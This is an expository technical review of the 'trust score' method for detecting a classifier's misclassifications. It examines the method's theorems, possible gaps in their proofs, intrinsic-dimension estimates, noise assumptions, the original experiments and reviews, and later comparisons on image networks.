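The filter achieves this without taking d as an input. On a manifold, the density estimate has r_k(x)^d in the denominator instead of r_k(x)^D, but sorting points by r_k(x) gives the same order for both exponents. *Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN* (Jiang, 2017), an earlier paper by the same first author, analyzes a clustering method and needs d to convert a known density level into a radius. Algorithm 1 gets its radius from the fraction α instead.

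Theorem 2 contains another apparent slip. Its upper limit on k uses the larger of 1 and β, but the proof requires the smaller. This makes no difference when β is 1. With β = 2 and d = 20, the correction means that the part of the bound that depends on k shrinks more slowly, as n^(−1/44) instead of n^(−1/24). The corrected rate matches Jiang's earlier result, and he leaves open whether any method could do better on manifolds when β is above 1.

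How much the theorem helps in practice depends on d, which has to be estimated. The number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^d, so going from k neighbours to 2k multiplies the radius by 2^(1/d), an increase of 41% in two dimensions and 3.5% in twenty. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated d for several image collections, using a related estimator based on the ratios between neighbour distances. The table combines their estimates with the average number of training images per class.

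| Dataset | Images per class | Estimated d | n^(−1/2d) | n^(−1/2D), raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6,000 | 7–13 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.994 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 7,300 | 9–19 | 0.61–0.79 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 13–26 | 0.72–0.85 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 11–23 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.999 |

With d in place of D, the bound falls by between an eighth and a half instead of barely changing. The gain is large in theory, but the rates are still slow. Even with d = 7, the lowest estimate for MNIST, halving the term would take about 16,000 times as many images.

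The output of a neural network layer can also vary in far fewer dimensions than the count of numbers in it. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated an intrinsic dimension of 19 for an image network's 512-number description of each image. With 5,000 images per class, using 19 instead of 512 would lower the leading term from 0.99 to 0.80.

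These estimates are rough. Pope and colleagues got encouraging results when they tested their estimator on artificial images generated from at most ten free numbers, with values around 10. But their estimate for CIFAR-10 doubles from 13 to 26 when the number of neighbours rises from 3 to 20. They also measured whole datasets, while the theorem concerns one class at a time. The figure for network layers is even less reliable. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the common estimators are heavily biased in high dimensions and provably do not track the true dimension of a network's layers.

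### Noise in all directions

Real data rarely lie exactly on a manifold. Theorem 3 allows a fraction η of a class's points to be noise spread through all D dimensions, as long as the filter removes a fraction α larger than η. The rate is the same as in Theorem 2. The filter now estimates the high-density set of the clean points, with α replaced by

α' = (α − η) / (1 − η).

With 5,000 points, η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the filter removes 1,000 points. If these include all 500 noisy points, the other 500 come from the 4,500 clean points, so α' is 500/4,500, or about 0.11.

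The filter can find the noise because noise that spreads in all directions has low density everywhere. A small ball of radius r centred on the manifold contains clean data in proportion to r^d and noise in proportion to r^D. Jiang and colleagues show that the ratio of noise to clean data in the ball is at most a constant times r^(D−d), so it approaches zero as the ball shrinks.

For example, suppose 9,000 clean points lie along a curve of length 1, and 1,000 noise points are scattered over a square of side 1 around it. A ball centered on the curve needs a radius of only about 0.0006 to contain ten points. A ball centered on a typical noise point, far from the curve, needs a radius of about 0.056, a hundred times as large. Sorting the points by radius therefore puts nearly all the noise among the largest radii, where the filter removes it. A few noise points may survive because they lie almost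 on the curve, but they are too close to it to change any distance much.

With α = 0, the filter removes nothing, so Theorem 3 can't apply if the data contain any noise. Neither can Theorem 4, which builds on it. This affects the image experiments of Jiang and colleagues, which used α = 0. If the data contain no noise and the aim is to find the whole manifold, α = 0 does no harm. The error is then the largest gap between training points, which shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). Setting α above zero doesn't guarantee that Theorem 3 applies either, because the user doesn't know η and chooses α by how well the score finds errors.

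Theorem 3 also covers only one kind of noise, clutter, where some points are pure noise and the rest are clean. It does not cover additive noise, which shifts every point off the manifold. Camera noise is additive because it slightly changes every photograph. Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2011) distinguish the two kinds in *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss*.

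The type of noise matters a great deal for the related problem of locating the manifold itself. Genovese and colleagues find that clutter leaves the best rate at about n^(−2/d), the same as with no noise. With additive Gaussian noise, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/log n. Halving 1/log n means squaring the number of points, for example from 5,000 to 25 million. *Minimax Manifold Estimation* (2010) gives a faster best rate, n^(−2/(2+d)), for additive noise that is perpendicular to the manifold. These limits don't apply directly to the trust score, which needs distances to classes and not the exact manifold. But additive noise gives the data a density in all D dimensions, so the relevant theorem is Theorem 1, with its much slower rate.

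Labelling errors don't match the noise in Theorem 3 either, although they are a main reason for having a filter. Suppose 5% of the images labelled "cat" show dogs. These images lie on the manifold of dog pictures rather than being scattered in all directions. If the cat and dog manifolds are of similar size and evenly covered, the mislabelled dogs are 19 times less dense than the cats. With manifolds of dimension d = 2, the dogs' nearest-neighbour radii would be 4.4 times the cats', and the filter would easily pick them out. With d = 20, their radii would be only 16% larger (19^(1/20) ≈ 1.16), and cats in an unusual pose could easily be that sparse.

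### From distances to the best classifier

Theorem 4 applies when every class meets the conditions of Theorem 3. Call the true high-density set of class i M_i, and let ε be the largest Hausdorff error over all classes. The theorem adds a margin assumption. For some γ and every input x, if

d(x, M_i) / d(x, M_j) < 1 − γ,

then class i is more probable than class j at x. With γ = 0.2, for instance, a class that is more than 20% closer than another must also be more probable.

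Let a be the true distance from x to the predicted class and b the true distance to the rival, the other class that the algorithm finds nearest. For enough training data, and with high probability, Theorem 4 states that

- if ξ < 1 − γ − (ε/(a + ε)) · (b/a + 1), the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier;
- if 1/ξ < 1 − γ − (ε/(b + ε)) · (a/b + 1), it agrees.

As the training set grows, ε shrinks to zero and the conditions become ξ < 1 − γ and ξ > 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.2, a score below 0.8 implies disagreement and a score above 1.25 implies agreement. The theorem gives no guarantee for scores from 0.8 to 1.25.

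The proof of disagreement takes two steps. The algorithm computes distances to the points the filter kept, so each distance is off by at most ε. The computed distance to the rival is therefore at least b − ε, the computed distance to the predicted class is at most a + ε, and

ξ ≥ (b − ε)/(a + ε) = b/a − (ε/(a + ε)) · (b/a + 1).

If ξ is below the theorem's threshold, b/a must be below 1 − γ. By the margin assumption, the rival class is then more probable than the predicted class, so the Bayes-optimal classifier would not choose the predicted class.

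For agreement, the same steps with a and b swapped show that a/b is below 1 − γ, so the predicted class is more probable than the rival. But agreement requires the predicted class to be more probable than every other class. The proof assumes this without showing it, as if the rival were truly the nearest of the other classes. The algorithm picked the rival by computed distance, however, and another class may actually be closer.

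An example with ε = 1 and γ = 0.4 shows how the argument can fail.

| Class | True distance | Computed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 5 | 4 |
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 8.2 | 9.2 |

The algorithm picks A as the rival because 9 is less than 9.2. Then 1/ξ is 4/9, or 0.44, which is below the theorem's threshold of 0.46, so the theorem implies agreement. But the ratio of the true distances to the predicted class and to B is 5/8.2, or 0.61, which is not below 0.6, so the margin assumption allows B to be the most probable class.

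The repair costs an extra error term. Every other class has a computed distance at least as large as the rival's, so its true distance is at least the rival's computed distance minus ε. Agreement therefore follows if

(computed distance to predicted class + ε) / (computed distance to rival − ε) < 1 − γ.

In the example this ratio is 5/8, or 0.625, so the repaired condition correctly gives no guarantee. The correction approaches zero as ε does, so the thresholds for very large training sets are unchanged. With only two classes there is only one possible rival, so the original proof holds. The peer reviewers do not seem to have caught the gap. One reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper reported being unable to follow all the proofs, and another wrote that the analysis appeared correct.

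The theorem holds for all inputs and all classifiers at once. The filtered sets don't depend on the classifier, so the theorem still holds when the classifier was trained on the same data.

### What agreement is worth

According to *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025), agreement helps identify correct predictions if the Bayes-optimal classifier has a low error rate. In the earlier example of the hundred scans, the Bayes-optimal classifier's error rate was 40%.

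Disagreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier is more informative than agreement. A prediction that disagrees is more likely wrong than right, however ambiguous the input, because another class is more probable and the predicted class must therefore have a probability below a half. Agreement only guarantees that no class is more probable, and with ten classes the predicted one could have a probability barely above 10%. The theorem therefore gives better support for flagging low scores than for relying on high ones.

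The theorem also doesn't justify ranking one high score above another. Scores of 3 and 30 lead to the same conclusion if both are past the threshold, but AUROC and the other measures of misclassification detection depend on how all the scores are ordered.

The theorem's margin assumption already contains much of its conclusion. The trust score rests on the idea that closer classes are more probable, and the theorem assumes this for true distances. It then proves that distances computed from a finite, noisy sample can be used in place of the true ones. Jiang and colleagues do not test the margin assumption on their datasets.

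When class sizes are unequal, the closer class may not be the more probable one. Suppose two classes on a line have bell-shaped densities with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 6 and cut off far from their centres. With α' = 0.05, their high-density sets run from −1.96 to 1.96 and from 4.04 to 7.96. If the classes are equally common, they are equally probable at 3, halfway between the sets, and the closer class is always the more probable one.

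If only 5% of inputs belong to the class centred at 6, the balance point moves to 3.49. That point is 1.53 from the common class's high-density set but only 0.55 from the rare class's, a ratio of 0.36. The margin assumption then holds only if γ is at least 0.64, so the theorem doesn't cover scores between 0.36 and 2.8. If only one input in a thousand belongs to the rare class, no useful γ exists, because an input at 4.1 lies inside the rare class's high-density set, at distance zero, even though the common class is still more probable there.

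The assumption must also hold far from all the training data, where nothing supports it. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, the input at 25 was 11 units from its predicted class and 22 from the other. For the input at 8, these distances were 2 and 5. With γ = 0.2, the repaired condition holds at 25 for any ε up to 3.7, but at 8 only for ε up to 1.1. The same error in the distances matters less when the distances are large, so the guarantee is easier to obtain for the input farther from the training data.

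However, slow rates don't prove that the score fails in high dimensions. Theorems 1 to 3 give upper bounds, and the true error may be much smaller. Singh and colleagues' limit applies to the worst density that meets their conditions, and a real dataset may be easier. The score can work even when the error is large, because it only compares distances. If sparse sampling adds 5 units to both of an input's distances, turning 4 and 10 into 9 and 15, the trust score falls from 2.5 to 1.7, but the predicted class is still the closer one.

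## The original experiments, from small tables to image networks

Jiang and colleagues tested experimentally whether the trust score ranks right predictions above wrong ones. The theorems address a different question, agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier. The trust score did better than the classifier's own confidence on small tables of data, but brought little or no improvement on image networks.

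### Reading the percentile plots

They report these comparisons as curves. For correct predictions, they discard the test predictions that score below a given percentile and plot the accuracy of the rest, so the curve at level 80 gives the accuracy of the top-scoring 20%. For wrong predictions, they reverse the order, so level 80 gives the share of errors among the lowest-scoring 20%. They call the height of either curve precision, and higher is better.

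The ten invented predictions used to illustrate AUROC, seven right and three wrong, give a point on each curve. On the curve for right predictions, level 30 keeps the top seven. Six of them are right, so precision is 86%. On the curve for wrong predictions, level 70 flags the bottom three. Two of them are wrong, so precision is 67%. A perfect score would put all three errors at the bottom and reach 100% at both points. A dotted vertical line in each plot marks the level where a perfect score would reach 100%, which is the error rate in the first kind of plot and the accuracy in the second.

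A peer reviewer asked whether the two curves are simply inverses of each other. They do contain the same information. If the classifier's error rate is e, and a share s of the lowest-scoring fraction q is wrong, the error rate among the remaining predictions is

(e − q·s) / (1 − q).

In the example this is (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 14%. However, different things are easy to see on each curve. If a classifier is 99% accurate, a useful score can raise the first curve only from 99% to 100%, while the share of errors among the lowest-scoring 1% could be anything from 0 to 100%.

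### Small tables

The first experiments used five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection kept at the University of California, Irvine. On each dataset, Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features. In each run they split the data at random into two halves with the same mix of classes, fitted the trust score on one half and evaluated it on the other. They averaged the curves over 20 runs.

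"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" compares the trust score with the classifier's confidence and with the 1-nearest-neighbour ratio, which is the ratio between the distances to the closest and second-closest classes. It reports that the trust score identified both correct and wrong predictions with consistently higher precision than either alternative, across the datasets and classifiers.

Comparing the trust score with the 1-nearest-neighbour ratio, the baseline, shows where some of the gain came from. Let d₁ be the distance to the closest class and d₂ the distance to the second closest. The baseline is always d₂/d₁, and larger values mean a clearer case. The trust score is also d₂/d₁ if the classifier predicts the closest class, but it is at most 1 if the classifier predicts another class. The two scores differ only on inputs where the classifier and the nearest-neighbour rule disagree,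 so those inputs must account for the whole gap between the two curves.

The comparison with the classifier's confidence is harder to interpret, because some of these confidences may have ranked predictions poorly for technical reasons. Google's released code trains random forests with the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library (ISTI-CNR, an Italian research institute, keeps a copy of the code as *trust score imported*). In 2018 the default was ten trees, each grown until every final group of training points contained only one class. Such a forest's confidence is the share of trees that vote for the predicted class, so it can take only a handful of values.

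If all ten trees agree on 60% of the test points, those points tie at a confidence of 1. The code keeps every point at or above the cut-off, so every level from 40 upwards selects the same 60% and the curve is flat. The trust score is a ratio of distances and rarely ties, so its curve can keep rising. Jiang and colleagues found it surprising that precision generally rose with the percentile level for the trust score but not for many of the baselines. If the published plots came from these settings, ties would explain part of this difference.

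The neural network in the code could have a similar problem. By default it has one hidden layer of 100 units and trains for 10,000 steps on 100 examples at a time, without stopping early. With 1,000 training rows, it would use each row about 1,000 times. Training this long can push confidences very close to 1, where some could tie because the code computes the softmax in 32-bit arithmetic.

The trust score's advantage still holds for someone who uses default settings, but the experiments don't show how much of it would remain against a forest of several hundred trees or a network with a well-chosen stopping point. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the score with calibrated confidences, reasoning that calibration usually leaves the ranking unchanged, at least with two classes.

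The plots also show standard error bands over the 20 runs, but these are probably too narrow. Any two random halves of a dataset share about half their points, so the runs are not independent, and more runs on the same table would narrow the bands without adding any data. The agreement across five datasets and three kinds of classifier is better evidence than the width of the bands.

### Better networks, smaller advantage

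In the next experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network on Digits, a small collection of handwritten digits, and stopped it after different numbers of steps to get different accuracies. The trust score beat the network's confidence at each stage, but by a smaller margin as accuracy rose. They suggest that the trust score adds less information beyond the network's own confidence when the network is better.

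Another explanation is that the two scores used different amounts of data. The network learned from batches of 50 examples, so after ten steps it would have seen at most 500, while the trust score can measure distances to the whole labelled training set from the start. Comparing them this early may be useful, but few people would deploy an unfinished network.

Part of the decline also comes from the first kind of plot itself. When a classifier is 80% accurate, removing errors can raise accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, but at 98% it can add only two. The gap between two curves on that plot can therefore shrink even if the rankings haven't become more alike. The curve for wrong predictions is less affected, since a score that ranks perfectly can still reach 100% on it.

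### Image networks

Jiang and colleagues then tested trust scores on four image collections. They used pretrained versions of VGG-16, a well-known image network, for the two CIFAR datasets and smaller pretrained networks for the other two. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy and the number of test images.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Classes | Accuracy | Wrong predictions |
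|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 99.07% | 93 |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 26,032 | 10 | 95.45% | about 1,184 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 93.56% | 644 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 70.48% | 2,952 |

They measured distances inside the networks instead of between raw images, and tried three feature spaces: the logits, the fully connected layer just before them (128 numbers in the MNIST network and 512 in the others), and that same layer reduced to 20 numbers with principal component analysis. They skipped density filtering (α = 0) and report that choosing another α by cross-validation did not help.

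The original paper concludes that on high-dimensional data the score may improve only slightly, or not at all, on the network's confidence. It puts the CIFAR-100 curves in the appendix and calls them "essentially a negative result". This fits poorly with the paper's discussion of Digits, which cites the later image experiments as evidence that the score can still add value when the classifier is very accurate.

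Small differences in these plots would be hard to interpret anyway. On MNIST, one percentile of the test set is 100 images, and the network made 93 errors. A perfect score would put all 93 in the lowest percentile, so the last few points of the curve contain most of the information about how well a score finds errors. If half of the 100 lowest-scoring images were misclassified, the standard error of that share would be about 5 percentage points. The paper describes one pretrained network for each dataset, and a different network with the same accuracy could make different errors.

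High dimension is also a doubtful explanation for the weak results. The trust score never used the images' many pixels. In the ten-class datasets, the logits are ten numbers and the reduced layer has 20, fewer than the columns in many ordinary tables. If dimension alone were the problem, the score should have done noticeably better in the logits than in the layer of 512 numbers, but Jiang and colleagues saw little difference.

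High accuracy is another possible explanation. It fits the results on Digits, and also those on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the networks classified between 93% and 99% of the test images correctly. But CIFAR-100 gave the clearest negative result, even though its network was wrong on three images in ten, which left plenty of errors to find. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. Each prediction also has 99 rival classes instead of nine, so another class may often be close even when the prediction is right.

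A third possibility is that the network had already used most of the information in the distances. When the trust score is computed on the logits, it starts from the same numbers as the softmax confidence for each test image. It adds only the positions of the training images' logits, and the network learned to produce logits from those same images. On a table, by contrast, the score could use distances between the original features, which a simple classifier such as logistic regression may have used badly.

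The experiments can't separate these explanations, because when Jiang and colleagues moved from tables to images, they also changed the classifier, its accuracy, the feature space and the filtering. Running the score on the CIFAR-10 features with networks of several accuracies would have separated some of the explanations.

### Which layer to measure in

Jiang and colleagues write in the related work section that the trust score generally performs better on more-processed layers, the ones nearer the network's output. This seems to conflict with the image section, where they report little difference between the layers they tried.

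Both statements could be true. The published image experiments compared only the last two layers of each network and a compressed copy of one of them, all of which are highly processed. Testing the first statement would require including early layers or the raw pixels.

The likely source is an experiment in the first version of the paper, posted on 30 May 2018, about six months before the conference. It used the large image network InceptionV3 and 20 classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Jiang and colleagues reduced the data to 20 dimensions, fitted the trust score on 10,000 images and tested it on 4,000, comparing ten of the network's inner layers. Layers closer to the logits generally gave higher precision. They reasoned that early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which later layers combine into something more useful for judging a prediction.

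The published version omits that experiment, so its readers see the general claim without the best evidence for it. Together, the two results suggest that moving from an early layer to a late one matters more than choosing among the last few. But this conclusion is based on a single network and 20 classes, and even at a layer where the trust score does better, it may not beat the softmax.

### From the first version to the published one

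The ImageNet experiment was only one of several changes.

| | First version, May 2018 | Published version, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Five UCI datasets and Phonemes, a speech dataset | Five UCI datasets |
| Networks of varying accuracy | MNIST, with different batch sizes and learning rates | Digits, with different numbers of training steps |
| Image collections | MNIST and 20 ImageNet classes | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
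| Layers compared | Ten inner layers of InceptionV3 | Logits and the layer before them |
| Baselines | Confidence, two distance scores and four trained error predictors | Confidence and the 1-nearest-neighbour ratio |
| Scope of the conclusion | Many datasets, classifiers and representations | Low- to mid-dimensional datasets |

The two versions of the paper report different results on MNIST. In the first, Jiang and colleagues trained several networks of the same design and reported that the trust score consistently beat the baselines, by a wider margin for the less accurate networks. Wrong predictions became harder to identify as accuracy increased, while correct ones did not become easier to identify. In the published version, which used a pretrained network with 99.07% accuracy, MNIST was among the datasets with little or no improvement. The choice of network seems to have mattered, though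 the first experiment also used a different split, with 44,000 training and 11,000 test images.

The published version also drops the trained error predictors, which were separate neural networks that learned to predict whether the classifier would be wrong from the input features, the classifier's confidence or both. According to the first version, the baseline models fell outside the range of the plot in the ImageNet experiment. Such predictors are difficult to train when the classifier makes few errors. A network with 99% accuracy provides only one wrong example for every 99 right ones, and often fewer on its training data.

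The claims for the trust score became more modest, though not everywhere. The first abstract called it a "considerably more effective alternative" to the classifier's own confidence. The abstract on Google's publication page calls it "more effective in many situations" but still describes it as "consistently outperforming" that confidence. The published paper's conclusion limits this claim to low- and mid-dimensional datasets. The code repository's description, as recorded by Ecosyste.ms, has no such limit and says the score is more effective than the classifier's own confidence, such as a neural network's softmax probability. Someone who read only the abstract or the repository page could easily choose the trust score for an image network, where Jiang and colleagues found the least benefit.

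### The reviewers' objections

The three peer reviews of Jiang and colleagues' paper differ most over the purpose of the experiments. The second reviewer found the evaluation easy to understand and persuasive, and the third thought it sufficient for a paper of this type. The first reviewer liked the comparison of deeper and earlier layers but objected to the score's name and the use of percentiles. The reviewer's comment about layers suggests that the submission still contained the ImageNet experiment.

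The first reviewer argued that trust requires someone who trusts, citing John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. A ratio of distances includes nothing about the person or the stakes. After reading the reply from Jiang and colleagues, the reviewer wrote, "I would caution against calling this trust," and still thought that they had not explained what the ranking was for.

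The published paper cites Lee and See but keeps the name "trust score". Its experiments involve no users, so they show which predictions an operator would see first, but not whether seeing the scores leads to better decisions. That may be enough for sending the lowest-scoring cases to a human. Showing the score to a patient or a moviegoer, as the paper's first version suggests, would require evidence about how people interpret it.

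The reviewer also pointed out that a percentile is not a probability, so a trust score at the 90th percentile does not mean a 90% chance of being right. On the MNIST network, a score that ranked predictions perfectly would put only correct ones above the first percentile. The paper doesn't resolve this, because the score is meant for ranking, but the published version explains the percentiles more clearly. It also corrects an error in the first version, which described using the negative of each score to find trustworthy predictions rather than suspicious ones.

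The reviewer also raised a more practical objection, suggesting that the percentiles be computed on the training set. Jiang and colleagues compute them on the test set, as the copy of the code at ISTI-CNR confirms. This is fair for comparing two rankings, because each score then flags the same number of predictions, apart from ties. But an operator who must decide on one case at a time can't compute percentiles this way, because the other cases haven't arrived yet.

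The training set would be a poor substitute, though, because the classifier has already seen its labels and will make unusually few mistakes on it. The released code keeps a training point from matching itself, but that doesn't solve this problem. A cut-off chosen on separate validation data would avoid it, as long as future inputs resemble that data.

The first reviewer's last major question was how good the nearest-neighbour classifier behind the score is. If it is more accurate than the classifier under test, a user might do better to switch to it than to use it as a check. The experiments section of the published paper doesn't give its accuracy. The 1-nearest-neighbour ratio only partly answers the question, because it measures how clear the nearest-neighbour decision is, not how often it is right.

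With two classes, the missing accuracy bears directly on the results. When the classifier and the nearest-neighbour rule disagree, exactly one of them is right. The trust score is below 1 on these inputs, so for the classifier to be wrong on more than half of them, the nearest-neighbour rule must be more accurate than the classifier.

Suppose the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 predictions right and the nearest-neighbour rule gets 950. If they disagree on 80, the classifier must be wrong on 65 of those and right on 15, so 81% of the predictions with scores below 1 are errors. If the nearest-neighbour rule instead gets 800 right and they disagree on 160, the classifier is wrong on 30 and right on 130, and the share of errors falls to 19%. That is still nearly twice the classifier's 10% error rate overall, so the score remains useful for choosing which cases to check.

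The second reviewer made the related point that a score better than the model's own confidence could improve a two-class classifier. Switching the labels helps for any group of predictions that are mostly wrong. In the first case above, switching all 80 predictions that score below 1 would correct 65 errors and introduce 15. The classifier would then be the same as the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives 950 correct answers. In the second case, switching would lose 100 correct answers, so the operator should send the 160 predictions to a person instead.

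## A 2019 comparison on image classifiers

The original experiments presented the image results only as curves, which showed little or no benefit from the trust score. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* and reported numerical results. The trust score clearly beat softmax confidence on one small network for handwritten digits, roughly tied with it on another, and did worse on every harder dataset. They suggested that the number of dimensions was the cause, but their own results fit that explanation badly.

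### Four scores on six classifiers

Four of the six classifiers follow the designs in the original experiments. MNIST and SVHN each use a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across an image, and the two CIFAR datasets use VGG-16. Corbière and colleagues added a simpler MNIST network with a single hidden layer, and SegNet, which assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel of a street scene from the CamVid dataset.

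They scored each classifier's predictions in four ways. The first two were softmax confidence and the trust score, which they computed with the code that Jiang and colleagues released. The third was Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units in a network at each training step, and Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time. It runs the network 100 times on the same image, averages the softmax outputs, and treats a spread-out average (high entropy) as a sign of error. The fourth was their own method, ConfidNet, a second network that reads the classifier's penultimate layer and learns from the training data to predict the softmax probability of the true class.

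The table gives AUPR-Error, the measure they focus on, in percent. The error rates, which are also the chance levels, come from the accuracies that *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) lists for these networks.

| Dataset and network | Error rate | Softmax confidence | Trust score | Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.95 | 37.70 | 52.18 | 38.22 | 57.37 |
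| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.90 | 35.05 | 35.88 | 38.50 | 45.89 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 4.56 | 48.18 | 43.32 | 43.87 | 50.72 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 7.81 | 45.36 | 38.10 | 46.40 | 49.94 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 34.04 | 71.99 | 66.82 | 72.59 | 73.68 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 14.67 | 48.53 | 20.42 | 49.35 | 50.51 |

Scores can only be compared safely within a row, because the chance level changes from row to row. The trust score is 14.5 points higher than softmax confidence on the simplest network, 0.8 points higher on the other MNIST network, and 5 to 7 points lower on SVHN and the CIFAR datasets. On CamVid it is 28 points lower and not far above chance.

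AUROC gives the same order as AUPR-Error in every row except one. On the convolutional MNIST network, the trust score has the higher AUPR-Error but the lower AUROC, 98.20% against 98.63%. AUPR-Error depends mostly on the lowest-scoring predictions, and the trust score places slightly more of the errors there. Errors that receive high scores also lower AUROC, and the trust score has more of those. At a cut-off that accepts 95% of the correct predictions, the trust score lets through 10% of the errors and softmax confidence lets through 5.56%. The network makes only 90 errors on the test set, so the difference is nine images against five.

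Monte Carlo dropout beats softmax confidence in five of the six rows, mostly by about a point. Corbière and colleagues object that its entropy is the same for a correct prediction with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 as for a wrong one with 0.35 and 0.65. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to softmax confidence, which is 0.65 in both cases.

### Five runs instead of one

The 2019 table has no error bars, and the false-positive rates in each row match whole numbers of errors from a single network. The 2020 extension repeats the image experiments five times and reports averages with their spread.

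| Dataset and network | AUPR-Error, softmax | AUPR-Error, trust score | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.25 ± 1.67 | 52.13 ± 1.79 | 97.28 ± 0.20 | 97.36 ± 0.10 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 36.08 ± 3.60 | 33.47 ± 3.82 | 98.49 ± 0.07 | 98.20 ± 0.23 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 46.20 ± 0.50 | 44.77 ± 1.30 | 92.93 ± 0.13 | 92.65 ± 0.29 |
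| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37 ± 0.69 | 41.80 ± 1.97 | 91.18 ± 0.32 | 87.87 ± 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30 ± 0.41 | 66.77 ± 0.52 | 85.85 ± 0.14 | 84.41 ± 0.15 |

The trust score's one clear win shrinks from 14.5 points to 4.9 between the two papers, and in AUROC it becomes a tie. The trust score's result hardly changed, but softmax confidence's result rose by almost ten points. That rise is nearly six times the reported spread for softmax confidence, so ordinary variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it. The training or evaluation may have changed. The 2019 figure probably overstates the trust score's advantage on small networks.

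On the convolutional MNIST network, the AUPR-Error order reverses and softmax confidence leads by 2.6 points, which is less than the spread of either score across runs. All the scores in a run are computed for the same network, so the spread of their per-run differences would be more informative, but Corbière and colleagues don't report it. The SVHN gap also narrows, to 1.4 points of AUPR-Error and 0.3 of AUROC.

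The CIFAR results hold up much better. On CIFAR-10, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over every possible cut-off, is 0.0127 (about 1.3%) for softmax confidence and 0.0180 (1.8%) for the trust score.

Monte Carlo dropout's small lead over softmax confidence mostly disappears. It is now ahead in AUPR-Error only on the convolutional MNIST network and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet still has the highest AUPR-Error on all five networks.

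Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), adds spreads to the earlier CamVid figures. AUPR-Error is 20.42 ± 1.02 for the trust score and 48.53 ± 0.34 for softmax confidence. The averages for all four methods match the 2019 values to two decimals. New training runs would almost certainly have changed them a little, so they are probably the old results and not a new check.

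All of these results come from one research group using the same datasets and code. The repeat runs show that the CIFAR ordering did not result from chance in a single training run, but they are not independent confirmation. The networks are also dated. In this comparison, VGG-16 classified 92% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the vision transformer in the 2022 rounding experiment reached almost 99%. The figures are best read as a comparison of the scores on networks typical of 2019.

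### How fair was the comparison?

Corbière and colleagues chose the best version of ConfidNet by its AUPR-Error on validation data, the same measure they then reported on the test set. Their description of the trust score mentions no tuning of k or α. This advantage makes ConfidNet's lead harder to interpret, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the trust score and softmax confidence, because they didn't tune softmax confidence this way either.

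Much of that lead on the CIFAR datasets also depends on a second training step. ConfidNet first learns from the classifier's existing features. The second step retrains a separate copy of the layers that produce those features, and running this copy roughly doubles the computation for each prediction. In Corbière's thesis, the first step alone gives an AUPR-Error of 71.30 on CIFAR-100, the same as the five-run average for softmax confidence. The second step raises it to 73.55. On CIFAR-10, the first step reaches 50.18 and the second 53.72, compared with 48.37 for softmax confidence.

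Corbière and colleagues note that the trust score's neighbour search takes a lot of computation and, more basically, that distances become less meaningful in high-dimensional spaces. They cite a 1999 paper by Beyer and colleagues, *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, and suggest that the second problem might explain why the trust score's performance drops on the more complex datasets.

### How distances lose contrast

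The effect is easy to calculate for random points. Suppose every point has D coordinates, each an independent Gaussian with variance σ². For two random points, the difference in one coordinate has variance 2σ², so its square has mean 2σ² and standard deviation 2√2·σ². Adding up D such squares multiplies the mean by D but the standard deviation only by √D. The relative spread of the squared distance, its standard deviation divided by its mean, is therefore

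(√D · 2√2·σ²) / (D · 2σ²) = √(2/D).

This is 1.0 for D = 2, 0.32 for D = 20 and 0.06 for D = 512. In two dimensions some points are many times closer than others, but in 512 dimensions almost all pairs of points are about equally far apart, and the nearest neighbour is only slightly closer than an average point. If the classes don't differ, the distances to the predicted class and to the nearest other class will be almost the same, so the trust score will be close to 1 for any input.

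A score that stays close to 1 can still rank predictions well. If every correct prediction scored 1.02 and every wrong one 0.99, AUROC would be 100%. Low contrast harms the ranking only if the random variation in the distances is large compared with the difference due to class.

Suppose two classes each form a Gaussian cloud like the one above, with different centres. The average squared distance between points of different classes is larger than the average within a class, and the difference is the squared distance between the centres. Dividing this difference by the within-class average gives a relative gap to compare with the relative spread √(2/D).

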